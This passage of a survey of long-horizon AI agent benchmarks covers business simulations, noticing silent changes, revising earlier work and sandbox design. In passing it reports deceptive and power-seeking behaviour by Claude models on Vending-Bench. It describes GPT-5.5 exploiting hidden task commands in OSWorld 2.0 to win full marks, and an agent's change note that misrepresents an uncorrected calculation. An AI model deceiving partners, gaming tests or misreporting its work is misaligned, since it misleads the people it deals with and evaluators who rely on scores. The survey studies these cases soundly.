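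An agent's score partly reflects how well it has worked out the simulator's rules. On EcoGym's content platform, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won by producing 643 items of middling quality, while the runner-up produced 326 better ones. The simulator's hidden formula rewarded quantity. Discovering that by experiment takes skill, but favoring quantity might not work on an actual website. Hu and colleagues report that four models beat human experts on this platform, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in their main results.

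A money score also doesn't measure how the agent made the money. If an agent gets a lower price by lying to a supplier, its balance goes up. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier behaviour.

An agent that keeps a simulated business open for a year may still have managed it badly. In *RetailBench* (2026), a supermarket simulation, GPT-5.5 kept the shop open for the whole period and finished with a net worth of 24,351, the highest of any model. A reference policy reached 131,510, but it had information that the agents lacked, so bad decisions account for only part of the difference.

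*MerchantBench* notes in a summary of its results that "long-running does not necessarily mean long-horizon". In E-Commerce Bench, 72% of all tool calls went on shipping orders, advancing the day, withdrawing revenue and putting stock on sale. An agent that repeats this routine 365 times is doing something closer to METR's thousand separate maths problems than to a year-long project. Only a few decisions, such as which clients to cultivate or how much cash to keep in reserve, affect the business for months, and the final balance combines their effects with those of all the routine ones.

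A long-horizon agent should also get better at the job over the year, but most did not. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 cases in which an agent bought an item again from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, the later prices were no better than if the same prices had come in random order. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes that model, but the calculation uses recorded prices, which leaves little room for favouritism.

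### A real shop run by an agent

Andon Labs has also had AI agents run real businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company went from one machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office to shops and cafes within a year. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that opened in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude models, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

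The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with empty front windows, no signs, no price tags and far too many candles. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports early revenue of only about $2,000. It quotes Andon Labs' Backlund as saying that Luna could do each task individually but might lack "a strategic element". In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

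A simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of, and an agent can infer many of them from its list of tools. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, customers respond to the price and the weather, but they always find the machine. An agent with a tool for changing prices knows that prices need attention, but an agent running a real shop has to work out for itself that the front needs a sign. Real customers can also be more inventive than simulated ones. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running an earlier vending machine to give away its entire stock.

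The simulations also simplify staffing. In YC-Bench, the agent can't hire or fire anyone, and all eight employees turn up every day. At Andon Market, one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder before it dismissed the worker. This resembles the failures in YC-Bench, where agents wrote good rules and then ignored them, so the simulations seem to capture a real weakness.

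One unprofitable shop is weak evidence about how well agents can run businesses in general. Many new shops lose money, nobody ran a comparable one with a human manager, and people did part of the work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the dismissal. *Business Arena* (2026), another simulated marketplace, notes that real markets have hidden information and no single right course of action, while simplified ones are easier to score but lose much of what makes business difficult.

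The shop also exposed a weakness that does not show up in most simulations. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. MerchantBench's harness prompts the agent every 12 simulated hours with a summary of recent changes, so the agent never has to decide when to look.

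## How can a test show whether an agent notices that the world has changed?

An agent must notice a change before it can revise its plan in response. In the office move, the agent needs to see the new delivery date on the supplier's tracking page to know that it should rebook the technicians and correct the email to staff.

A test can show whether an agent notices changes only if the world can change without the agent acting and the agent has to find those changes itself. If the world changes only when the agent acts, looking twice only wastes steps. A world like MerchantBench's cannot test this either, because the harness summarises the changes for the agent.

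Silent changes also happen in real software. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending identical requests to a set of online tools over 77 days. Seven of the tools changed behavior, although the version numbers of all 16 servers stayed the same.

### VibeLifeBench

*VibeLifeBench*, published in August 2026, has 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten areas of everyday life, such as travel, renting a home and preparing for an exam. The median task covers 29 simulated days. The agent works with imitation services, including email, a calendar, a bank and a flight-booking site. A typical task uses seven of the 22 services.

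Each task follows a script of dated events grouped into stages, with a median of 24 stages per task. A stage may cover one busy day or two quiet weeks. The script contains four kinds of event.

| Kind of event | Number in all tasks | Does the agent get a turn? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | 2,247 | Yes | The user asks how to carry insulin on a plane |
| World observation | 1,798 | Yes | A visa office reports a new rule |
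| Notification | 1,925 | Yes | A scheduled reminder arrives |
| Silent change | 1,483 | No | A flight's record changes to "delayed" |

After a silent change, the agent cannot read the new value until some other event gives it a turn.

At the end of each stage, programs inspect the services, the agent's files, its sent email and its replies. A typical task has 58 checks with different weights, and the score is the share of the total weight that the agent earns. Breaking a safety rule or exceeding the budget lowers the score the most. If nothing needs doing, staying silent counts as correct.

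### A family trip to Japan

In one task, the agent assists Li Wei, a product manager in Shanghai who is taking her parents to Japan for 20 days. The script runs from 17 April to 16 May 2026. The agent starts with files about the family and a list of what it may do without asking. Li Wei sends only seven messages during the month, and the agent has to work out several requirements from the files.

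Her mother's passport expires on 8 November, too early to meet Japan's entry rule as the task defines it. Her father has diabetes, so he must carry his insulin on board, with a doctor's letter in two languages, and declare it at customs. The budget is fixed at 60,000 yuan, and the agent has to keep a running total because no service adds up the spending.

On 18 April, a fake email arrives demanding a fee to speed up the visa. The next day, the airline swaps the aircraft, and the agent should choose new seats. On 21 April, the visa system blocks the mother's application because of her passport, a problem that a good assistant would have raised before anyone chose flights. A week later, an uncertain typhoon forecast becomes firm. The agent should only watch the forecast while it is uncertain, then propose a new route and wait for permission once it is firm. On the last day, the return flight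 is more than four hours late.

The seven models tested tended to fail at the same points. They did not choose new seats, keep a running total or save an alternative plan for the typhoon. No agent refused the fake email in any run, but that does not necessarily mean that any agent paid. The most heavily weighted checks usually require a lasting record, and an agent that ignored the email would not have left one.

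The published timeline also shows that the agent is later alerted to some of the "silent" changes. A notice soon asks it to judge whether the email is genuine, and an advisory follows the aircraft swap. An agent that failed at either point had been told where to look, so the total of 1,483 probably overstates how many changes an agent has to discover unaided.

The passport problem is also flawed. Under the task's rules, Japan requires six months' validity from the date of entry. A 20-day trip that ends on 16 May begins in late April, when the passport still has more than six months left. The visa system's figure of 5 months and 22 days roughly matches the validity left on the return date. An agent that calculated the validity correctly could have found no problem and lost credit for not reporting one.

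### What the VibeLifeBench scores show

The table gives each model's average score over three runs per task, then the share of stage-by-stage checks it passed early and late in the timeline. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not tested.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Checks passed, first third | Checks passed, last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 | 52.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.1 | 47.4% | 33.1% |
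| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.5 | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5 | 46.8% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.4 | 45.9% | 32.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.6 | 42.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.1 | 42.6% | 27.4% |

Every model passed 10 to 15 percentage points fewer checks in the last third of a task than in the first. Task length doesn't seem to explain the drop, because two-month tasks were no harder than three-week ones, and the correlation between a task's score and its number of simulated days was only +0.02. The late checks may be more difficult, or they may depend on earlier work that the agent got wrong. A tester could find out whether timing itself matters by placing the same event early in one version of a task and late in another.

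The scores also provide little evidence about noticing in particular. *VibeLifeBench* sorts its checks into abilities by looking for keywords in their names, and 41.8% of the failures fit none of the categories. Claude Opus 5's pass rates in the five named categories were all between 28% and 35%, including 32% for propagation and recovery, the category closest to noticing.

*VibeLifeBench* concludes that models routinely miss unannounced changes. This is plausible, but the benchmark does not compare how models respond to the same change with and without an announcement. Without that comparison, its results cannot distinguish an agent that never noticed a flight delay from one that noticed it and did nothing.

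### Separating noticing from acting

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind. An agent booking a clinic appointment first sees the location of a session, which then changes in the clinic's database when the agent starts to fill in the booking. The software confirms that the agent received the old location before the change, since otherwise the agent would hold no outdated belief. A scripted run confirms that the task is still solvable.

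The location changes in every run, and only the information on the confirmation page differs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the page showed nothing extra, two of 16 when it showed a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when it showed the new location. The agent could nearly always act on the change once it saw it, so the failures came from not noticing. The reminder may have helped so little because following the link used some of the agent's 48 permitted actions.

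The result was very different in a second task, where the agent approves insurance claims and the policy's payment limit changes before it decides. Opus 5 re-checked the limit without help and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right unaided and nine when the page showed the current policy again. The instructions for this task mention the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions give no such hint. A few words in a request may therefore determine whether an agent re-checks, and a benchmark that always uses the same wording could make an agent seem much more or less observant than it is.

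These samples are small, but the method is sound and other benchmarks could copy it. Kadu and colleagues also include runs in which nothing changes or only an unrelated record changes. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) uses a stable control, in which the agent repeats its work in an unchanged world. If an agent fails as often in the control as it does when the world changes, the change did not cause the failures.

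### Gaia2: events that arrive while the agent is thinking

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), Meta's successor to GAIA, tests agents in 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone. The phone's clock keeps running while the model works out its next step, whereas most simulated clocks stop. If a model takes a minute to answer, a minute passes on the phone, and a friend's message may arrive in the meantime.

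The conference slides for *GAIA2* give an example from its Adaptability category. The user asks the agent to schedule a call with Kaitlyn tomorrow and one with Adelaide on Friday, and explains what to do if either person reschedules or cancels. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday. The agent has to remove the outdated entries, check for conflicts and write to the right people.

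This requires the agent to revise its plan, but the agent hardly has to notice the change itself, because the harness inserts new notifications into the prompt before each step. By default, these cover incoming emails, messages and calendar changes. The user has also told the agent what to watch for. These events test how an agent responds to news, as do the messages that arrive during OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Froger and colleagues also built a setting in which only the user's own messages trigger a notification. That setting would test noticing, but their main results use the default.

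The best Adaptability scores were 42.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking and 40.4% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The running clock mattered most in the Time category, where agents have deadlines. For example, the agent asks some colleagues who will order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 at high effort passed none of these scenarios. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while models were thinking, GPT-5 passed 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore caused many of the failures, and a benchmark with a frozen clock would have missed it. Scores measured with a running clock depend on server speed as well as the model.

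*SCLATE* (2026) reports a fault in the original grading software. In some Time scenarios, the software grades the run at the agent's first message to the user, so an agent that sends a progress note and then finishes on time still fails. The fault probably does not explain GPT-5's improvement, which came from changing only the clock, but it could have lowered the scores of agents that keep the user informed.

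These figures are also old. In June 2026, the newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* were from September 2025. In August, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version of the benchmark, covered Adaptability but left Time and two other categories for later, on the grounds that they were the farthest from being solved.

### When an agent's own notes go out of date

An agent that works for the same employer for months also relies on notes from earlier tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep these notes current. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and clinical records. In each application, the agent does 16 to 32 tasks in a row and saves what it learns about where things are and which rules apply. One to three times during the sequence, some of these locations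 or rules change without notice.

Suppose a delivery directory moves but the delivery policy stays the same. The agent should correct the path in its notes and keep the policy. It might find the new directory and finish the task but leave the old path in its notes. Or it might rewrite the whole entry and lose the policy. All three could earn the same task score, so Huang and colleagues also grade the notes. They use GPT-6 Astra as the grader, although it is also one of the 20 models tested. A second OpenAI model agreed with about 99% of its decisions.

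Notes help a great deal. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model, averaged 81 out of 100 with notes and 26 without. On the first task after a change, it scored only 50 with notes, and after finishing that task it had recorded only 38% of the new information.

Agents were better at keeping valid notes than at replacing outdated ones. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been correct before the change. Agents had correctly recorded 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Meanwhile, their notes retained 88% to 91% of the information that was still valid.

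Some of this delay is reasonable, because an agent may not need the changed information straight away. In the file-management application, Huang and colleagues traced 122 outdated items and checked whether the agents had looked up the new values. After the first affected task, 101 of them had no recorded lookup. After the fourth, agents had looked up 118, but 26 of those were still missing or wrong in their notes. In 14 of the 26 cases, an agent had recorded the new value correctly and then lost it. The notes were therefore out of date at first mainly because agents hadn't looked up the new values, and later because they failed to record or keep them.

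Acting on an outdated note may also cause an error that reveals the change. GPT-5.5 tried to save a file in a directory that had moved, received an error and added a warning to its notes. Two tasks later, it looked up the new directory, corrected that one detail and used the directory successfully in five more tasks. It revised its notes well, but it had an error to alert it to the problem. The clinic agents in Kadu and colleagues' basic condition received no such error. A benchmark should report results separately for changes that cause errors and changes that don't, since an agent that handles the first kind well may still miss the second.

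### Several tasks at once

Noticing a change should be harder for an agent with several jobs, because one job may change while the agent is working on another. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of workload by varying the number of OSWorld office tasks in a single session from 12 to 46. As the number rose, one computer-using agent's completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%, and two other agents' rates also fell.

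Jaye and colleagues attribute the decline to four causes: the context window fills up, the agent confuses details from different tasks, dependencies between tasks become tangled, and the agent must keep deciding what to do next. All four are plausible, but the experiment does not measure them separately, and the rates are based on very few completed tasks: 16.7% is two out of 12, and 8.7% is four out of 46. Each session also had a six-hour limit, which allows half an hour per task for 12 tasks but less than eight minutes for 46. An agent that worked equally well throughout would still complete a smaller share if it ran out of time.

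In the same 46-task session, the agent completed 16.3% of the tasks when working inside CORPGEN, a harness with layered plans, stored memories and separate sub-agents. This suggests that better organisation helps under a heavy load. It does not show that the agent would notice more changes, because the agent received every task at the start and nothing was scripted to change during the session. A more relevant test would change a record in one job while the agent was working on another, then measure how long the agent took to notice.

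### Simulated days and real days

Simulated time makes a month-long test practical, but it also removes the waiting between events. In *VibeLifeBench*, the script jumps from event to event, and about 30 events per task give the agent a turn, roughly one for each day of the median task. The agent has to decide what to look at, but not when its turns happen. In Gaia2, an agent that chooses to wait skips to the next event.

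A real assistant would have to set its own reminders, and one that forgot would miss the deadline. Designers could test this in a simulation by giving the agent a turn only when a person writes to it or when it has scheduled one.

Over real weeks, an agent also faces restarts, expired passwords and replacement models, which a short simulated run can leave out. The CORPGEN harness can carry an agent's memory from one working day to the next, but Jaye and colleagues ran all their experiments within a single day. In a simulation, 29 days appear in the model's input only as dates and records, so two uneventful weeks add almost nothing to the difficulty. This may be why scores on VibeLifeBench hardly vary with the number of days.

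### Can an agent earn credit by checking everything?

An agent could find most silent changes without any judgement by re-reading every record at every opportunity. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many resources each re-read uses.

| Test | How the agent can learn of a change | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|
| *VibeLifeBench* | Reading the record at its next turn | No direct cost to the score |
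| Gaia2 | Usually a notification | Time on the running clock |
| EnvOS, clinic booking | Reopening the original record | Some of its 48 actions |
| ReScopeBench | An error or a new lookup | Part of a limited budget |

In *VibeLifeBench*, checking each of seven services once in each of 24 stages would take 168 tool calls, fewer than the 316 that Claude Opus 5 makes per run. In the Japan task, the agent's instructions include reading everything at the start of a stage. Checking alone would not earn a high score, since the agent still has to act on what it finds. But a benchmark that doesn't penalize checking cannot distinguish an agent that suspects a particular booking has changed from one that reads everything by routine.

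Some newer designs therefore limit the checks. *ERRAND* (2026) caps the number of actions an agent may use for checking. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, count each check as one step and compare agents that check at random or at regular intervals with agents that choose what to check. They also measure what share of the agent's final beliefs are true, separately from whether it finished the task. This measures noticing more directly than task success does.

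One ReScopeBench task shows how too much checking can do harm. The agent had a budget of 17 units for correcting four clinical records. Correcting a record used two units and looking at one used five, so the agent could look at one record and still correct all four. GPT-5.4 looked at three records and could then correct only one. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro looked at only one, which was marked as doubtful in its notes, and corrected all four. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected all four without looking at any, which worked because their notes were still right.

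A check is worth making when

chance that the fact has changed × cost of acting on the old fact > cost of the check.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the desk delivery has moved since the agent last looked, and a wasted visit by the technicians would cost $600. The expected loss from not checking is $30, so opening the tracking page is worthwhile, but paying someone $50 to visit the warehouse is not.

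Testers can also count false alarms. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) includes changes that don't affect the work, which expose a system that raises an alarm at every change. In the office move, an agent that rebooks the technicians because the furniture van is two hours late has noticed the delay but misjudged its importance.

However, the penalty for checking should be close to the burden that checking imposes in practice. An agent can read a tracking page every morning with little effort, and a careful assistant probably should. A benchmark that penalised this heavily would favour agents that take more risks. Telephoning the supplier every morning should carry a larger penalty, because it uses up the supplier's time and patience.

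## How can a test show whether an agent revises its earlier work?

An agent that knows about a change still has to correct everything the change affects, including work it has already finished. To show whether the agent does this, a test needs earlier work by the agent itself, a change that makes part of that work wrong, and a checker that examines everything the agent should have corrected.

Testers can list those places in advance if they record what each piece of work relies on. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) traces this idea to the truth-maintenance systems of the late 1970s, which stored the reasons for each belief and revised the belief when a reason no longer held. For an agent's files, it gives a rule that amounts to

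files to revisit = everything that depends on a changed source or on a check that failed last time.

Including the failed checks keeps unfinished repairs on the list. The agent should leave everything else alone, because a careless revision can damage work that is still correct. For example, if only the seating plan changes, the agent should not edit the lease.

### Mistakes, new facts and changed requests

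An agent may have to revise because it made a mistake, because a fact changed, or because the client now wants something else.

| Reason to revise | In the office move | Was the earlier work right at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own mistake | It ordered 28 sockets for 40 desks | No |
| A new fact | The desks will arrive on day eight | Yes |
| A changed request | Ten employees will now work from home | Yes |

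An agent correcting its own mistake can check its work against the original requirements, but it often has to find the mistake without help. A new fact usually comes from outside, and the agent's difficulty is tracing how it affects the earlier work. When the request changes, the agent also has to work out how much of the old request still applies. If ten employees will work from home, the office needs fewer desks, but the agent still has to keep to the budget and account for the end of the lease.

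### DeliverBench: projects built on the agent's own files

DeliverBench, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, requires all three kinds of revision. They worked with 13 experts to rebuild 11 projects from real materials in fields such as auditing, contract drafting and drug safety. The original projects took weeks to months. Each rebuilt project has between six and 21 subtasks, for a total of 150, and 64% of the input files arrive after the start. The agent keeps the same workspace throughout, and nobody replaces its earlier files with correct ones.

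In one project, the agent helps a digital infrastructure company refinance its debt. It reviews the company's finances, taxes and permits, drafts loan terms, builds a financial model based on them, and assembles six documents for signing. During the project, it receives a rate notice and comments from lenders. If the agent forgets to update a term in the model, the error carries over into the next subtask, which builds on the same workbook. A simulated lender also asks about the documents the agent has circulated, so different agents may have to answer different questions.

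Each project gets two scores. The intermediate score is the average of the subtask scores, with each subtask judged by what the agent could have known when it submitted the work. The final score covers the finished package, including the quality of each file, whether the files are consistent with each other, and whether the client could use the package as a whole. Requirements carry different weights, certain faults deduct points, and a fatal fault reduces the final score to zero.

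| Model and harness | Intermediate score | Final score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen Code | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi CLI | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.2, Claude Code | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 |

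The final score was lower than the intermediate score in 69 of the 77 system-project pairs. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means little, because each system has only one result per project. The models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why the final scores are lower

The intermediate and final scores use partly different requirements, so comparing them does not by itself show that agents do each part well and then fail to keep the parts consistent. The intermediate scores use 3,828 criteria. The final scores reuse only 1,150 of those and add 313 about agreement between files and 172 about the package as a whole.

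The added criteria probably don't explain why the final scores are lower. The seven systems averaged between 38.1 and 65.7 on the quality of individual files, which the reused criteria measure. They did better on agreement between files (50.9 to 73.0) and on the package (56.1 to 74.3). The reused criteria may be harder than the 2,678 that Liu and colleagues left out of the final score, which would make the final scores lower even if the agents had maintained every file perfectly.

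Some of the drop should still reflect poor revision. The final score uses the project's final requirements, so a report that was right at first can lose points because the agent never updated it. Testers could isolate this effect by comparing results on the same 1,150 criteria at first submission and at the end.

Fatal faults also widen the gap for two systems. Kimi K3 scored zero on the refinancing project and GLM 5.2 scored zero on the drug-safety project. Without those projects, Kimi K3's gap shrinks from 11.3 points to 8.0 and GLM 5.2's from 18.5 to 15.3.

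The audit project provides more direct evidence about revision. After a reviewer raised several problems, all seven systems met the four criteria that directly addressed those problems. Only four passed a check that the corrections had reached the other affected files, and only one passed a related check that a reader could trace the corrections from file to file. This is a single project, but unlike the overall scores, its checks distinguish responding to feedback from updating the other files affected by the corrections.

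### A correction that went no further than a note

In a financial review of a manufacturing group, new feedback corrected a 2026 payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 wrote the right amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the schedule of capital spending, so the calculations still used it. Anyone who read the note would assume the agent had made the correction, and a program that searched the workbook for the new number would find it. A better checker would recalculate the total and test which payment it included.

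GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar error in the audit. It revised its summary to say that nobody had verified whether a set of records was complete, but left the claim that the set was complete in the detailed workpaper.

Claude Opus 5 recovered from a worse failure in a forensic investigation of supply-chain payments. In the second of 14 subtasks, it did not submit a required workbook of reconciled transactions and scored zero. During the third, it noticed the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, from data it had kept. It could then refer to the transactions in its later analysis. Its final score of 84.1 was the highest for that project.

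The other 13 subtasks average 93, but the zero remains in the intermediate score and lowers it to 86. The final score does not penalise the delay. The intermediate score therefore matters more to a colleague who needed the workbook on time, and the final score to a client who sees only the finished package.

Claude Opus 5 caught its error and GLM 5.2 did not, possibly because a missing file breaks every reference to it, while an outdated payment still produces plausible totals. Similarly, GPT-5.5 discovered an outdated note in ReScopeBench when its attempt to save a file failed. The Claude and GLM cases are too few to establish this explanation, and they come from different models. Testers could check it by planting both kinds of fault in the same project.

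### AgencyBench: repair with a list of faults

Revising is easier when someone tells the agent exactly what is wrong. *AgencyBench*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, has 138 tasks across 32 scenarios, such as building a board game and then adding features to it. If a submission earns less than 60% of the points, a simulated user tells the agent every rubric item it failed and why.

GPT-5.2's pass rate was 28.1% with one round of feedback and 53.1% with two. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 15.6% to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28.1% to 37.5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 9.4%. All four models date from late 2025.

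The percentages are multiples of 1/32, so they appear to count whole scenarios. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed three scenarios both times, and Kimi K2 Thinking's 300% improvement was a rise from two scenarios to eight.

A second round also gives the agent another attempt, which can help even without feedback. A control group that tried again without feedback would show how much of the gain came from the feedback. The pass mark is also lenient, since an agent can pass with four of ten faults still in place. AgencyBench therefore shows that some models make better use of another round than others, but it gives little evidence about whether they can find faults or trace their effects. Agents may not look very hard for faults on their own, since they spend only a small share of their effort on repair in OSWorld 2.0.

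### Changing requirements in code

Software suits tests of revision because a program can re-run every earlier test after each change. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method in FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in existing software projects. In one task, the agent extends a drawing program so that a menu can create connected shapes. The user then asks for connecting lines that follow a shape when someone drags it. If a line stays behind, the user reports the fault.

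The request for moving lines adds a new requirement, while the report requires the agent to repair its own work. FeatureLoop records the two separately. Each task has two to eight stages, with at most two rounds of correction per stage. At every stage, programs test the new feature, all earlier features and whatever worked before the task began.

| How the agent receives the requirements | Tasks completed, average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
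|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of faults | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Agents did better when requirements arrived in stages, so late requirements do not necessarily hurt performance. Working in stages let the agents focus on one feature at a time and gave them several sessions instead of one.

Repair was much harder than adding features. On the first attempt, agents correctly implemented 77.3% of the requirements that contained information they could not have had earlier. When a stage failed and the user reported the faults, agents got everything working within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the second covers only stages the agent had already failed once and requires every feature to work. A single persistent fault can also make several later stages fail. Still, new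 work often broke earlier work, as 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed a later check.

In 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent either skipped a relevant test of what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, a new routine might pass the agent's own test while the live program kept using the old one. The payment in DeliverBench is similar because the correction existed but the calculation did not use it.

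*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measures the damage to earlier work more directly. Agents write programs from scratch and extend each one through a series of checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints across the benchmark. Each checkpoint is scored with and without the tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed 28.1% of checkpoints without the earlier tests and 14.8% with them. So at almost half of the checkpoints where its new work was right, some earlier feature had broken or had never worked.

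An agent's own early design can make revision harder. In one SlopCodeBench problem, a search tool has to handle only Python files at first, and later also JavaScript, C++ and other languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program finishes the first checkpoint easily but has to rewrite much of its code at the second. Across the benchmark, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem.

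Faults also spread when later features depend on earlier ones. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents develop seven software projects through 98 linked milestones. The agents kept adding features but broke existing ones faster than they could fix them, until progress stalled. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored highest, at 38%.

### When the client changes the request

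A test that only adds requirements, as FeatureLoop does, would miss an agent's failure to drop an old one. In DeliverBench's interior-design project, the client decided to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the new requirement, but its list of active decisions still included keeping the dressing table, along with the follow-up work.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when a user's request changes partway through a task, using 181 web tasks. A user who asked for a daytime flight may later add a condition, such as nonstop flights only, or replace one by asking for an overnight flight instead. The user may also say that an overnight flight is acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent has to check the prices to learn which condition applies. The change arrives when the agent reaches a defined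 point, such as seeing the first search results, so fast and slow agents receive it at the same stage.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest success rate of five models, 43.1%, but it also helped construct the tasks and judged the results. Results improved when the instruction was rewritten and the browser kept its state, and got worse when the browser was reset. Agents may therefore struggle partly because they have to combine a series of messages into one current request, and starting over seems to work less well than revising.

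*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves a coding agent's state partway through a job and lets it continue twice, once with a change and once without. The changes include new facts, corrections and revised goals. It includes the unchanged run because a low success rate after changes does not alone show that the changes caused the failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones.

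In one case, a colleague added a function while GPT-5.6 Sol was working on the same project. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests still passed, and only a separate check on the colleague's work revealed the deletion.

But the changed continuations also have extra requirements, such as looking at the current state before editing. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol applied a correction properly but failed because it had also added a test outside the permitted files. As in DeliverBench, the drop is due to both failures of revision and stricter marking.

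*AGIBenchmark* (2026) compares two versions of a task. One gives the agent the right information from the start, and the other gives it an outdated fact and later an explicit correction. Both versions end with the same information and requirements, and an answer based on the old fact always fails. If an agent does worse on the version with the correction over enough runs, the need to revise must be the reason.

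In most of these tasks, the correction arrives when the agent first uses the fact, usually before the agent has acted on it, so the agent has to rethink but has nothing to undo. Only the software tasks deliver the correction after the agent has begun to edit files. In the office move, the agent can easily change the staff's arrival date before announcing it, but afterwards it has to send 40 people a second email. In SWE-Shift, the share of cases in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded both with and without the change was 20 percentage points lower for late changes than for early ones, although a few weaker models did slightly better with late changes. Testers should therefore deliver the same correction both before and after the agent has acted on the old information.

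## What must a realistic web or desktop sandbox contain?

A test of revision needs an environment where the effects of the agent's actions persist. In the office move, the mail server has to keep the email the agent sent to staff, the supplier sites have to record orders, and the bank balance has to fall when the agent pays someone. A tester can send the agent to real websites or build copies of them.

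### Live websites and self-hosted copies

Real websites have the clutter and contradictions of real work, but they change between runs, and many block automated visitors. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026), a benchmark on the live web, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes blocked and read an archived copy of the page instead. This was resourceful, but an archived page may be out of date.

A tester also can't let agents place real orders. Odysseys mostly limits its tasks to searching, browsing and comparing. *ClawBench* (2026) has agents fill in forms on working sites, and its software intercepts the final request before anything irreversible happens. The tester can then see that the agent tried to book the movers. But no booking exists, so the movers never write back to ask for a different date, and the agent never has to undo anything.

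A tester who hosts a copy of a website or application can set its starting contents, reset it, and read its records at the end. *WebPageBench* (2026) uses this control to log every event on a page and rerun the same task with a different version of one button or menu.

A copied site, however, contains only what its designers thought to include, and it may contain things that no real site would. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.5 had to book a room on an imitation hotel site and struggled with a moving pop-up. The model read the site's code, found hidden commands labelled with the task number, used one to open the checkout page, and received full marks.

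### The contents of OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks on a virtual desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first OSWorld. The environment has ordinary desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and several application portals. Most of the websites have invented names, such as MailHub for the Gmail imitation, so that an agent that closes a tab does not end up on the real service. The agent can still search the open web.

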